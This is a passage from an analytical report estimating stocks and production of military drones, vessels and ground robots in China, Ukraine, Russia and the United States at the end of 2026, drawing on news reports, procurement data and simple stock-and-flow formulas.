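There are other signs besides Cloud Shadow that state firms are designing for volume. *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) reported that the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) was due to show two cheap drones meant for mass production, the CH-1B and CH-1C, at the same airshow. In September a CASC subsidiary opened a 1.2-billion-yuan ($178 million) drone plant in Beijing, according to *CASC Unit Launches Unmanned Systems Hub* (China eVTOL News, 2026). These are investments in future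 production, and the number of drones they have delivered is unknown.

### How many drones civilian factories make

State-owned companies dominate Chinese military drone production, with help from universities and private firms, according to Defense One (2025). But China's advantage in numbers comes mostly from its civilian industry. DJI alone accounts for over 70 percent of global personal drone sales, according to *Civilian Skies, Military Ties*, a briefing from the data company Datenna (Burke and Grumbach, 2026).

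China probably makes between five and seven million drones a year. ThePrint's *Cheap, deadly, mass-produced* (2026) reports that China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, about a quarter more than a year earlier. At that rate, it exports 4.8 million a year. Burke and Grumbach put the fleet inside China at 3.29 million or more. If a civilian drone lasts three to five years, replacing that fleet takes another 700,000 to 1.1 million a year, and the fleet's growth requires more. One of the forum posters guessed 600,000 small drones a month, or 7.2 million a year, which is slightly above the estimated range.

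An unknown share of these drones are too light to carry a useful charge, but crop-spraying drones can lift tens of kilograms.

Government policy is pushing output up. The current five-year plan makes a pillar industry of the "low-altitude economy", the official term for commercial activity in the airspace below 3,000 metres, including deliveries, farming and inspection. According to Burke and Grumbach, civil drone production was worth nearly $26 billion in 2025, and the sector is forecast to triple by 2029. ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026) reports that regulators are replacing approvals with simple filings for flights below 120 metres. It also describes a district of Chongqing that is adapting the city's car and motorcycle supply chains to drones, much as AVIC has done.

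Some estimates of this industry's potential wartime output are absurd. *AS CHINA BUILDS UP DRONE CAPABILITY* (Margaronis and Policarpo, 2026) repeats a claim from Small Wars Journal that civilian factories could retool to make almost a billion armed drones a year. That is more than 140 times the highest output estimated above. It would take about four billion motors and, with even a one-kilogram charge in each drone, about a million tonnes of explosive.

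### What conversion would take

Suppose instead that Beijing gave the PLA half of the export production, about 200,000 drones a month. With 1.5 kg charges, they would need 300 tonnes of explosive a month, about as much as 30,000 large artillery shells contain. China's munitions industry could probably supply that. Making 200,000 safe and reliable fuzes a month would be harder, unless the PLA accepted the improvised ones common in Ukraine. The PLA has at least tried arming drones crudely. Pictures in Army Recognition's *China’s Army Adopts Advanced FPV Drone Tactics* show a soldier preparing an FPV drone armed with a hand grenade.

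Ordinary civilian radio links are easy to detect and jam, and an enemy may be able to take over the drone. Chinese engineers have already updated drone encryption to block the kind of takeovers that Ukrainian electronic-warfare teams attempt, according to Defense-Aerospace's *China's Expanding Drone Arsenal Reveals Strength of Civil-Military Integration*. Installing more secure radios on the assembly line would be much easier than refitting millions of drones that people already own.

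Private companies sell many of the missing parts. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, examines products that Chinese companies and research institutes advertise as civilian technology. They include data links with a range of 100 km and heat-resistant coatings that absorb radar. One small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, offers a vision module that recognises targets by itself and fits a 10-inch FPV quadcopter. Hosford doubts that any of these has much of a civilian market. The study has no sales or stock figures, so it doesn't show whether anyone has bought these products.

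Complete weapons may also be on sale. Awesome Capital's *China Produces "Baby Shahed" Kamikaze Drones For $500* (2026) describes a 3,000-yuan (about $450) attack drone from the civilian company FLYControl, with a range of 20 to 30 km. This is a weaker source, a blog post that repeats a post on X, but the price fits what Russia and Ukraine pay for FPV drones.

Burke and Grumbach have firmer evidence of links between civilian firms and the military. At least 24 percent of the companies in their data that attended a large civilian drone expo in Shenzhen had provable ties to the defence industry. Among companies that first attended in 2024 and returned in 2026, defence procurements rose from an average of 2.8 per company before the first visit to 4.5 after it. They suggest that the expo helped, but companies that were doing well were also more likely to return, so some of the rise may have other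 causes.

The PLA would need only a small share of its personnel to use drones in large numbers. A pilot who launches four drones a day, 25 days a month, uses 100, so using 200,000 drones a month would require 2,000 pilots. With crews of three to six, as in Ukraine, that is 6,000 to 12,000 people out of about two million in the PLA. Organising the crews is harder. FlightGlobal, summarising a study of PLA writings, reports that units lack standard procedures for deploying drones and struggle to fit them into joint operations.

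China could probably switch from civilian production to making 100,000 or more small armed drones a month within six months of deciding to. The six months is a guess, based mainly on the time needed for fuzes and training. None of that potential output counts towards the current stock.

### Official reports, tenders and training

The Department of War's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), reports that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and that the PLA has tried to absorb Ukraine's lessons about autonomous platforms quickly. The passage on those lessons gives no purchase figures. Still, the assessment makes large orders in 2025 and 2026 more believable, because drones for a war in 2027 would have to arrive by about now.

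PLA procurement notices are a more promising source. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 records since 2020, including 1,617 tenders that matched Chinese keywords for "smart" or "intelligent" technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, analyses 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024.

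These are counts of notices, and a single notice can cover a software study or a thousand drones. To estimate the stock, a researcher would have to pick out the notices for attack drones, add up quantities where the PLA gives them, and divide contract values by a likely unit price where it doesn't. The result would be a minimum, since the PLA may never publish notices for its most sensitive purchases.

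Some drones that China orders may also never arrive or may not work. According to an ISW weekly update, the PLA's procurement website asked in August 2026 for tips about corruption in buying for the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. It had made similar requests about the Air Force in December 2025 and the Cyberspace Force in August 2024. None of these requests was specifically about drones, but they are a reason not to assume that any Chinese order is delivered in full (a delivery ratio of 1).

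The most direct evidence of small attack drones in regular units comes from state television. In August 2025 China Defense Blog (2025) reported on a broadcast about an infantry company in the 115th Medium Combined-Arms Brigade, in which one squad member was an FPV drone operator. The broadcast shows that the PLA has created the role but not how common it is, because this was a celebrated unit of the kind that gets new equipment and television coverage early.

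Chinese stocks can also be estimated from the number of drones the army's infantry would need. The army has about 80 combined-arms brigades, or about 8,000 infantry squads if each brigade has 100. If one squad in ten had an operator with 20 drones, the army would hold 16,000. If one in four had an operator and there were 50 drones for each operator, counting depot reserves, it would hold 100,000. The Poly order would supply more than 110 drones for every infantry squad in these brigades, with or without a trained operator.

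### The Chinese stock at the end of 2026

The table gives the resulting estimates for expendable attack drones. Like the American figures, they exclude large reusable combat drones, vessels and counter-drone equipment.

| Type | Low | Central | High | Evidence and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones | 16,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | Low and central: the squad role reported by China Defense Blog, with guesses for its spread and the drones per operator. High: the Poly claim, delivered in full. |
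| Swarm drones launched from trucks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | ISW's figure of 96 drones per Atlas system. The number of systems (about 10, 50 or 200) is a guess. |
| Converted J-6 fighters | 200 | 200 | 200 | A Reuters report of more than 200, cited by ISW. |
| Cloud Shadow | 0 | 500 | 10,000 | High: a full year of secret production at the lower of the two normal rates. Central: a guess. |
| Other long-range one-way drones | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Guesses. |
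| **Total, rounded** | **17,000** | **110,000** | **940,000** | |

The J-6 row has the best evidence because a specific count exists. J-6s are obsolete jet fighters that China has fitted with automatic flight controls so that they can fly one last mission without a pilot. The Atlas row is only partly based on evidence. State television has shown the system, in which a launcher carries 48 drones and a command vehicle coordinates 96, but nobody outside China knows how many the PLA has bought.

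The total depends mostly on the row for short-range drones, whose central figure is an informed guess. Taiwan's own planning suggests that this figure isn't wildly high. According to ISW, Taiwan's cabinet asked for 208,200 one-way attack drones in its original drone bill, although the version that the legislature passed in August 2026 left out the numbers. A PLA stock of 100,000 would be about half of what a much smaller military wanted. But ISW also thinks that the PLA still prefers sophisticated drones and swarms to masses of cheap ones, so the true figure could be well under 100,000. The high figure assumes that purchases from other companies have replaced any Poly drones that the PLA has used in training or let go out of date.

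The central estimate for China is between three and four times the American one of 30,000. But the ranges overlap so much that the United States could currently have more expendable attack drones on hand than China, even though Chinese factories can build far more of them. For long-range drones, including the J-6s, the central Chinese figure is about 2,700, close to the top of the American range of 1,000 to 3,000. That may soon change, because a single year of Cloud Shadow production at 10,000 would add more than three times the current central estimate for China.

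## Using the Ukraine war to measure production, use and stock

Ukraine and Russia probably each use hundreds of thousands of small attack drones a month, so their war is the only large source of data on how quickly armies use up such weapons. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who need foreign money and want their drone units to look effective. But they publish separate figures for production, missions and hits, so readers can detect some of the exaggeration by comparing them.

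### Ukrainian output

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to *Game of drones*, a commentary from OSW, a Warsaw think tank that studies Eastern Europe. OSW expected Ukraine to make more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over two million FPV drones. The defence ministry later gave a slightly lower total for 2025, more than four million, and said it wanted more than seven million in 2026 (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, April 2026).

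Other figures for 2026 are larger. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). He may have multiplied a recent month's output by twelve, which would give a higher number than the factories will make in the calendar year if output is growing quickly.

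The highest estimate for FPV drones alone is eight to nine million produced in 2026. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives this figure in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). He leaves out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, so the total for all types would be higher. But this is one person's estimate, and it is so close to the official capacity figure that the two may not be independent.

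Powers (2026), in the October article *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, drew on a ministry press release about a single procurement agency. That agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and had ordered 5.5 times as many. The increase is probably so large because the agency now buys a larger share of Ukraine's drones. If national output had grown at the same rate, the country would be making about 15 million drones a year, well above even Zelensky's figure. OSW reports state contracts for only 1.6 million drones in 2024, when the country made 2.2 million, and volunteers had paid for many of the others.

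### How Ukraine counts hits

In April 2026, Ukrainian units flew nearly 357,000 drone missions and hit more than 160,700 verified targets, according to commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi in UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026* (2026). March was similar, with over 11,000 missions a day and more than 150,000 hits, according to hromadske (2026). Hits rose to nearly 180,000 in May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month, but chief commander says don’t relax* (2026), although the headline wrongly describes the rise in hits as a rise in production.

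The monthly record so far is October's, at more than 257,000 hits, almost 2.5 times January's number. The year's total had passed two million by November 19, according to Укрінформ's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). Ukraine does not appear to have published a mission total for all its forces since April.

These numbers are fairly consistent. The monthly figures imply about 700,000 hits from January to May, which leaves 1.3 million for the next five and a half months. That average of about 230,000 a month is believable if the best month was 257,000. So the ministry and the general staff are probably using the same records, though this doesn't show that every recorded hit was real.

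Ukrainian units in the Army of Drones Bonus programme earn points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. They log their hits in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) says that in April the programme confirmed 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded, and that video evidence supported every strike.

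This reward gives a crew much more reason to film and submit every success than to log a drone that lost its signal halfway to the target. Two units may also claim the same vehicle, and a video of an explosion often doesn't show whether the target was beyond repair. A strike on almost anything the Russians use, from a truck to a drone crew's position, can count as a hit. Of the two million hits in 2026, about 320,000 killed or badly wounded a soldier.

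### Why a mission is not a drone used up

April's missions averaged 0.45 hits each. According to 24 Канал's *Кожні 41 секунду* (2026), the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military, reported flying 255,605 missions and hitting 64,807 targets in October, or 0.25 hits per mission.

Most of the difference probably comes from reconnaissance. About 104,000 of the branch's October missions were reconnaissance flights, and the ratio for the 151,500 strike missions is 0.43. The strike ratio was also 0.43 from September to November, when the branch flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets, according to h.ua's *СБС за три місяці виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій* (2026). The April ratio for all forces is close to the branch's strike ratio, so the general staff may have left out most reconnaissance flights, or ordinary brigades may log fewer of their failures.

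Even a strike mission doesn't always use up a drone. Heavy bomber drones drop their charges and fly home, so one aircraft may account for dozens of missions. Mission counts can also understate how many drones are used up. A crew may send three FPV drones after one truck and log a single mission, and many drones crash in training, arrive broken or burn in a depot without flying a mission.

The strike ratio still allows a rough estimate of use. If hits continue at about October's rate, Ukraine will finish 2026 with about 2.35 million hits. At 0.43 hits per strike mission, that is 5.5 million strike missions. If reusable bombers fly 10 to 30 percent of these (a guess), expendable drones will fly the other four to five million. The same calculation for October alone gives about 600,000 strike missions and 420,000 to 540,000 expendable drones.

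The costs reported by the Unmanned Systems Forces are broadly consistent with this hit rate. Hitting one Russian soldier cost an average of $1,050 over the autumn, falling from $1,212 in September to $859 in November. At $500 a drone, $1,050 pays for about two, and 0.43 hits per mission means 2.3 missions per hit. The match may be partly luck, because FPV prices vary by a factor of three and one explosion can wound several people. OSW's estimate that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target also fits, since many hits only damage the target.

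Seven million is a reasonable figure to use for Ukraine's output of drones of all types in 2026, with a range of five to nine million. At seven million, two to three million drones would fall outside the estimate of expendable drones on strike missions. Reconnaissance drones, bombers, interceptors, training, manufacturing faults and unlogged failures could easily account for that many. OSW describes home workshops, uneven quality standards and more than 250 models in the Unmanned Systems Forces alone, so waste is probably high. Output of five or six million would also fit. Ten million is harder to believe for the calendar year, because about half of the drones would have to go somewhere other than a logged strike.

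### Russian output

Russia reportedly plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. РБК-Україна attributes both figures to Ukrainian intelligence, via Bloomberg. It also cites the Ukrainian general staff's claim that Russia plans to make three million more FPV drones than in 2025, which implies that it made a little over four million that year. Neither the Russian government nor any independent organisation appears to have published a count that confirms or contradicts this.

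An enemy's estimate has some value, because Ukraine examines Russian drone wreckage every day and has strong reasons to find out what is coming. But a general who wants allies to pay for more drones also benefits from a high estimate of Russian production. And 7.3 million is a plan, so Russian factories could fall short of it even if the intelligence is correct.

Another Ukrainian claim suggests that they have. In June, Syrskyi said that Ukraine had 1.5 times as many FPV drones as Russia. If both countries were meeting their plans, Russia would be slightly ahead. If Ukraine is building seven million, the claim implies that Russia is building about 4.7 million, though Syrskyi may have meant drones at the front rather than drones built. Russia is unlikely to be limited by a shortage of people to fly them. Its drone forces had 101,000 people in early April and were due to reach 165,500 by the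 end of the year, according to hromadske. Even if Russia built all 7.3 million drones, it would have only six a month for each person already in the force.

Russia's output of short-range attack drones in 2026 is therefore probably between 3.5 million and 7.3 million, with five million as a central estimate.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for factory output of the Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, either. Launches are the best substitute, because over a year or more Russia can't launch many more drones than it makes or imports. In April, Ukraine detected 6,583 long-range drones of the Shahed, Gerbera and Italmas types, according to UNITED24 Media (2026), though many Gerberas are cheap decoys. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 4,859 drones of the Shahed family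 alone that month. Others got through.

Russia is also switching to faster, jet-powered versions. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 530 of these in August and more than 2,730 in September, and that Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said it could launch up to 6,500 in November. His forecast may be too high. It would require about 217 a day on average, and Russia launched 77 on the day he spoke, though its raids vary a lot in size. The jump from August to September could mean that a new production line had reached full speed or that Russia had been stockpiling the drones.

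Russia probably launches 5,000 to 10,000 long-range attack drones of all types a month. Ukraine may be producing a similar number. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was making about 300 a day, or 9,000 a month.

### From production to stock

Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes its drone stocks, and wartime figures are too uncertain for the stock rule to work well. Ukraine may have made two million more drones than it used this year, or it may have made no more than it used.

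A different formula needs no figure for use:

*average stock = flow × average time in storage*

Queueing theorists call this Little's law, and it applies to anything that arrives, waits and leaves. If a shop sells ten loaves an hour and each loaf stays on the shelf for half an hour, the shelf holds five loaves on average. For drones, the flow is the number that leave the factories each month, and the wait is the time from factory to launch. Seven million drones a year is about 583,000 a month, so if the average drone waits a month and a half, about 875,000 are in storage at any time.

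The next table varies both inputs for Ukraine:

| Average time in storage | 5.5 million a year | 7 million a year | 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 230,000 | 290,000 | 420,000 |
| One month | 460,000 | 580,000 | 830,000 |
| A month and a half | 690,000 | 875,000 | 1.25 million |
| Three months | 1.4 million | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |
| Six months | 2.75 million | 3.5 million | 5 million |

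The storage time matters more than the output figure, but it is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured it. Some of the rows are still much more plausible than others. OSW reported that a typical brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. A brigade this short of drones will launch new ones within days, so most of the waiting must happen earlier, during inspection, transport and distribution. Supply has since improved a great deal, so the wait may have grown. Six months seems too long, because it would mean that 3.5 million drones, worth about $1.75 billion at $500 each, were sitting in warehouses during a war that uses hundreds of thousands of them. One month seems about right, with half a month and three months as reasonable limits.

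That gives Ukraine about 580,000 drones, with a range of 290,000 to 1.75 million. These numbers include reconnaissance and other reusable drones, so the number of expendable attack drones is somewhat lower. But the formula uses average output for the year, and the pace has been rising. October's hits were about 30 percent above the monthly average for 2026, so the stock in December may also be above average.

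The largest raids give a minimum for stocks of long-range drones. Russia launched 700 strike drones on April 1, about three times its daily average for that month, so it must have had at least that many ready. Ukraine also launches large raids. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in mid-November. The ministry has reasons to exaggerate, but even 1,000 would be more than three days of Ukrainian production at the August rate.

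Here is the resulting estimate for Russia:

| Russian expendable attack drones, December 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range output per year | 3.5 million | 5 million | 7.3 million |
| Time in storage | Half a month | One month | Three months |
| **Short-range stock** | **150,000** | **400,000** | **1.8 million** |
| Long-range launches per month | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
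| Time in storage | Ten days | One month | Two months |
| **Long-range stock** | **2,000** | **7,000** | **20,000** |

The storage times for Russia are also guesses, with less evidence behind them than those for Ukraine. Even so, Russia probably holds more expendable attack drones than the United States (central estimate 30,000) and China (110,000) combined. It also seems to have more than twice as many long-range drones as China. But Russia would use up its whole stock in about a month if production stopped.

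### Why designs age within months

Stored drones lose value quickly, which is one reason for an army at war not to build up a reserve by making more drones than it launches.

Most FPV drones need a radio link on a particular frequency band. Once the enemy captures a few drones of one model, its engineers can tune jammers to that band, which makes every stored drone with the same radio less useful. OSW reports that Russia has put thousands of jammers along the front, covering several bands, and cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones the two sides used in 2024. Drone makers respond by changing frequencies or adding software that can finish an attack without the link, and then the other side adapts again.

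Fibre-optic drones show how quickly a new type of weapon can spread. The pilot steers the drone through a thin cable that unwinds behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia first used them in the summer of 2024 and had large numbers by early 2025, when they helped to push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine had tried the idea in 2023 and dropped it. It tested new versions in March 2025 and delivered the first ones to its troops in April. In little more than half a year, the new type went from first use to mass use, and existing stocks of jammers and older drones lost much of their value.

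A useful life of six to twelve months against a well-equipped enemy would fit this history, but that is a judgment based on one example. The radio and software go out of date first, while frames and motors last for years and batteries for perhaps one or two. The radio and software can be replaced if there are enough people and spare parts, but no single refit would suit the hundreds of models in service. An army would do better to store motors, frames and explosives, keep the factories running, and install the radios last. Fibre-optic drones are a partial exception because they have no radio link to go out of date.

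How quickly a drone becomes obsolete also depends on the opponent. A drone that Russian jammers would stop near Pokrovsk would still work over a city where the police have no jammers. A general planning for the front should stop counting it after a few months, but an estimate of what drones could do in a coup should include such "obsolete" drones until their batteries fail, which takes closer to one or two years.

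### What a ceasefire would do

The next table applies the stock rule to a ceasefire after which Russia uses almost none of its drones. It starts from the central estimates of a stock of 400,000 short-range drones and production of five million a year. It leaves out training and exports, which would reduce the totals.

| Share of wartime output that continues | Stock after six months | Eventual stock if drones last one year | Eventual stock if drones last two years |
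|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.9 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Half | 1.7 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| A fifth | 900,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| None | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |

Russia seems unlikely to keep making drones at its full wartime rate once the war ends. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, but the government cancelled most of its contracts after the Second World War, and in 1946 they built fewer than 2,000 military aircraft. FPV drones are much cheaper than bombers, however, and a Russian government that expected the war to resume would want to refill its depots. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers and workers would also be leaving the war effort, so the government might not want to close the factories at the same time.

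If between a fifth and a half of production continued, the stock would grow to between two and four times its current size within six months. Trained crews would be leaving the army over the same period, so Russia could have far more drones but fewer people able to fly them.

The effect on long-range drones could be larger, because they stay usable for several years and few would expire. If Russia makes about as many as it launches, a year of full production after a ceasefire would raise its stock from 7,000 to about 91,000. Production at a fifth of that rate would still raise it to about 24,000.

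## Counting aircraft, vessels and ground robots built to be reused

Apart from some Replicator purchases and Ukraine's bomber and reconnaissance drones, the stocks estimated so far consist of weapons that destroy themselves in use. Armed forces are also buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that are meant to be reused, so their numbers can build up over many years. A country that builds 50 aircraft a year, each lasting 15 years, ends up with 750. Reusable systems also carry far more than single-use ones, and some can watch or guard a place for days, which matters to anyone trying to control a population.

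### American combat aircraft

The most ambitious American program is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force intends to have at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

That looks like a cut, because earlier plans were for 1,000 or more. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, used 1,000 as a planning figure, based on at least two CCAs per fighter, but called it "somewhat arbitrary", as Janes' *Aiming high* reported. In April 2024 he told lawmakers that the Air Force might buy as many as 2,000 through the late 2030s, though only about 100 by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2025 the magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs* still put the goal at more than 1,000. Army Recognition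 described a later plan for 150 or more by 2031.

The larger totals had distant deadlines or none. The most ambitious of these figures for the early 2030s is 500 aircraft, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as a step up from recent plans.

Very few of the aircraft exist yet. Anduril's Ohio factory produced its first Fury in July 2026, when General Atomics was starting to manufacture its competing Vengeance (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September, General Atomics delivered a Vengeance to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for testing (Stassis, 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). Another Vengeance has since fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).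 There doesn't seem to be a public total, but 10 to 30 aircraft, including prototypes, is a reasonable guess.

Judging by the budget, the Air Force will have difficulty reaching 500 CCAs by 2032. It asked for $996.5 million in fiscal 2027 to start buying them. At about $30 million each, the price it originally aimed for, that pays for 33 at most. If an aircraft takes two years from funding to delivery, Congress would have to fund most of the other 450 or so in fiscal 2028 to 2030, which means about 150 a year at $4.5 billion a year. Officials say the price is turning out to be below $30 million, but the program would still have to grow several-fold almost immediately.

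The Air Force is also developing a cheaper successor to the MQ-9 Reaper, the propeller-driven armed drone it has flown for two decades. It wants 100 of these successors by 2029 and 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop. Until then it will rely on its remaining Reapers, which numbered roughly 200 in the mid-2020s. The Army has a smaller, related drone, the Gray Eagle. The nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles that the Air Force hopes to buy over five years count as expendable weapons because they fly only once.

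### American vessels

The U.S. Navy had four small uncrewed boats at the start of 2025 and close to 400 by the end of the year, an admiral said in DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. The admiral expected the number to reach about 500. This is the fastest growth in any American reusable fleet, but many of the boats are not weapons. The Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes most of its types as used for experiments. One, the wind-powered Saildrone Voyager, watches the sea for up to 100 days at a time, and another, still under development, delivers supplies. The Corsair, a 24-foot boat that can carry about 1,000 pounds (450 kg) over 1,000 nautical miles, according to gCaptain, is a better candidate for armed use. Its maker, Saronic, says it can support strikes.

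The number of medium vessels has grown much more slowly. The same admiral expected the Navy to have about 11, but in June 2026 it still had four and hoped for 30 by 2030, according to Navy Times (2026). In September it ordered 30 from three companies at an average of $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). The first should arrive before October 2027.

These vessels are essentially fast, empty decks that will carry standard shipping containers fitted with sensors, radio relays, supplies or weapons, according to Senate testimony by two Navy officials (Gassler and Trinque 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). Their jobs include scouting and harassing an enemy fleet, and crewed ships will keep control of them in the hardest fighting. The number of armed vessels therefore depends on how many weapon containers the Navy buys, not only on the number of hulls.

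The Navy's long-term plan has 83 uncrewed vessels in the fleet by 2031, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). The Navy would buy 47 medium vessels by then, plus 16 large underwater ones for $1.1 billion. That makes 63, so the other 20 would have to be vessels it already owns or buys in some other way. Vessels it orders in 2031 are also unlikely to be in service that year. The same plan has only 72 medium vessels in 2056, which suggests slow growth after the first orders.

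Boeing delivered the Navy's first extra-large uncrewed submarine, a test version of the Orca, in December 2023. Probably fewer than ten have followed, though the exact number is unclear.

### Chinese aircraft and submarines

China's large drones appear regularly at airshows and parades, where a full-size model can look just like a working aircraft. Evidence of flight is a better test because it shows that at least one working aircraft exists, although it doesn't show that the PLA has bought any.

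The CH-7, a stealthy flying wing with a wingspan of about 27 metres, passes this test. It first flew in December 2025, seven years after its makers showed a full-scale mock-up at Zhuhai. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, reports that its developer promised to bring "full-scale operational units" of the CH-7 and another drone, the CH-9, to this month's airshow. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, could not confirm that the CH-7 on display was a real aircraft, and notes that the number built is unknown. It is currently a surveillance drone that can fly for 16 hours, but an engineer on the project told Zhao that it would eventually carry weapons.

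The CH-9 is a five-tonne propeller aircraft that can carry up to 490 kg of bombs, missiles or torpedoes. According to its published specifications, it can fly for up to 40 hours fully loaded. Zhao gives no production figure and calls it an export model, so some or all of those built may end up in other countries.

There is stronger evidence that the GJ-11, a stealthy strike drone, is in service. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of one flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter, and satellite images from earlier that year showed several at an air base in Tibet. This suggests a small operational force, but we can't tell the size of the whole fleet from one base. China also has an unknown number of older armed drones with propellers, and is testing flying wings that are much larger than the CH-7 and that it has never officially acknowledged, according to Trevithick.

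The 200 or so converted J-6 fighters are already in the expendable total.

Large uncrewed submarines are the hardest to count. China drove at least two types through Beijing on trucks at its September 2025 parade, and analysts have found what appear to be much larger ones in satellite images of the coast. The parade shows that China is interested in such submarines, but not that it has a stock of them, and China has released no figures.

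### Ground robots

Ukraine has by far the most useful data on ground robots. Its defence ministry wanted to contract 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Military Times (2026). By the end of July it had contracted over 22,000, nearly double the 2025 total, according to the ministry's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). These comparisons imply a 2025 total between about 11,000 and 12,500. Another figure in circulation for 2025, nearly 15,000, may include robots that units and volunteers bought themselves.

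Deliveries lag well behind contracts here too. At one point, units had received only 1,028 of the 3,062 robots they had ordered through a state marketplace, according to Euromaidan Press.

Nearly all of these robots are used for transport. Each takes 200 to 300 kg of ammunition, food or water to the front, or brings back a wounded soldier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August.

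The number of missions also helps to estimate how many robots are in working order. The Lowy Institute cites a unit that used one robot for 18 trips in a month. If every robot made that many trips, about 1,400 could have carried out all of August's missions. Most robots probably make far fewer, because they break down, wait for repairs or fail to return from an early trip. At an average of five trips a month, the missions would have required about 5,000 robots. That seems a fair central estimate for Ukraine's working fleet, with a range of 2,000 to 10,000. It is much smaller than the number of robots ordered.

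Armed robots are a small minority of ground robots. Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, says that "a very small number" serve in combat roles (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). It also says that combat missions are increasing every month. By September, Ukrainian troops had carried out dozens of assaults using remotely operated robots with gun turrets, according to UNITED24 Media. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, though soldiers must have recharged and reloaded it in that time.

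The largest ground robot assault so far seems to have been near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, in the autumn of 2026. Russian sources said that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed with explosives, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. No soldiers went with them. Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones stopped the attack. A ground robot is slow and easy to see from above, so it needs protection from cheap drones, much as a truck does. The robots might do better against an opponent without drones.

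The United States is buying far fewer ground robots. It committed over $115 million to ground robot programs in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. That would buy 1,150 robots at $100,000 each. But the Pentagon is pursuing more complex autonomous machines than Ukraine's, and some of the money is probably for development, so a few hundred robots is more likely.

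### Legged and humanoid robots

Some armed forces already use robots with legs. Around 2021 the US Air Force began using a few unarmed four-legged robots from Ghost Robotics to patrol Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. China included four-legged "robot wolves" in its 2025 parade, and Chinese state media have shown similar machines with rifles in exercises. Neither case provides an order figure from which to estimate the stock.

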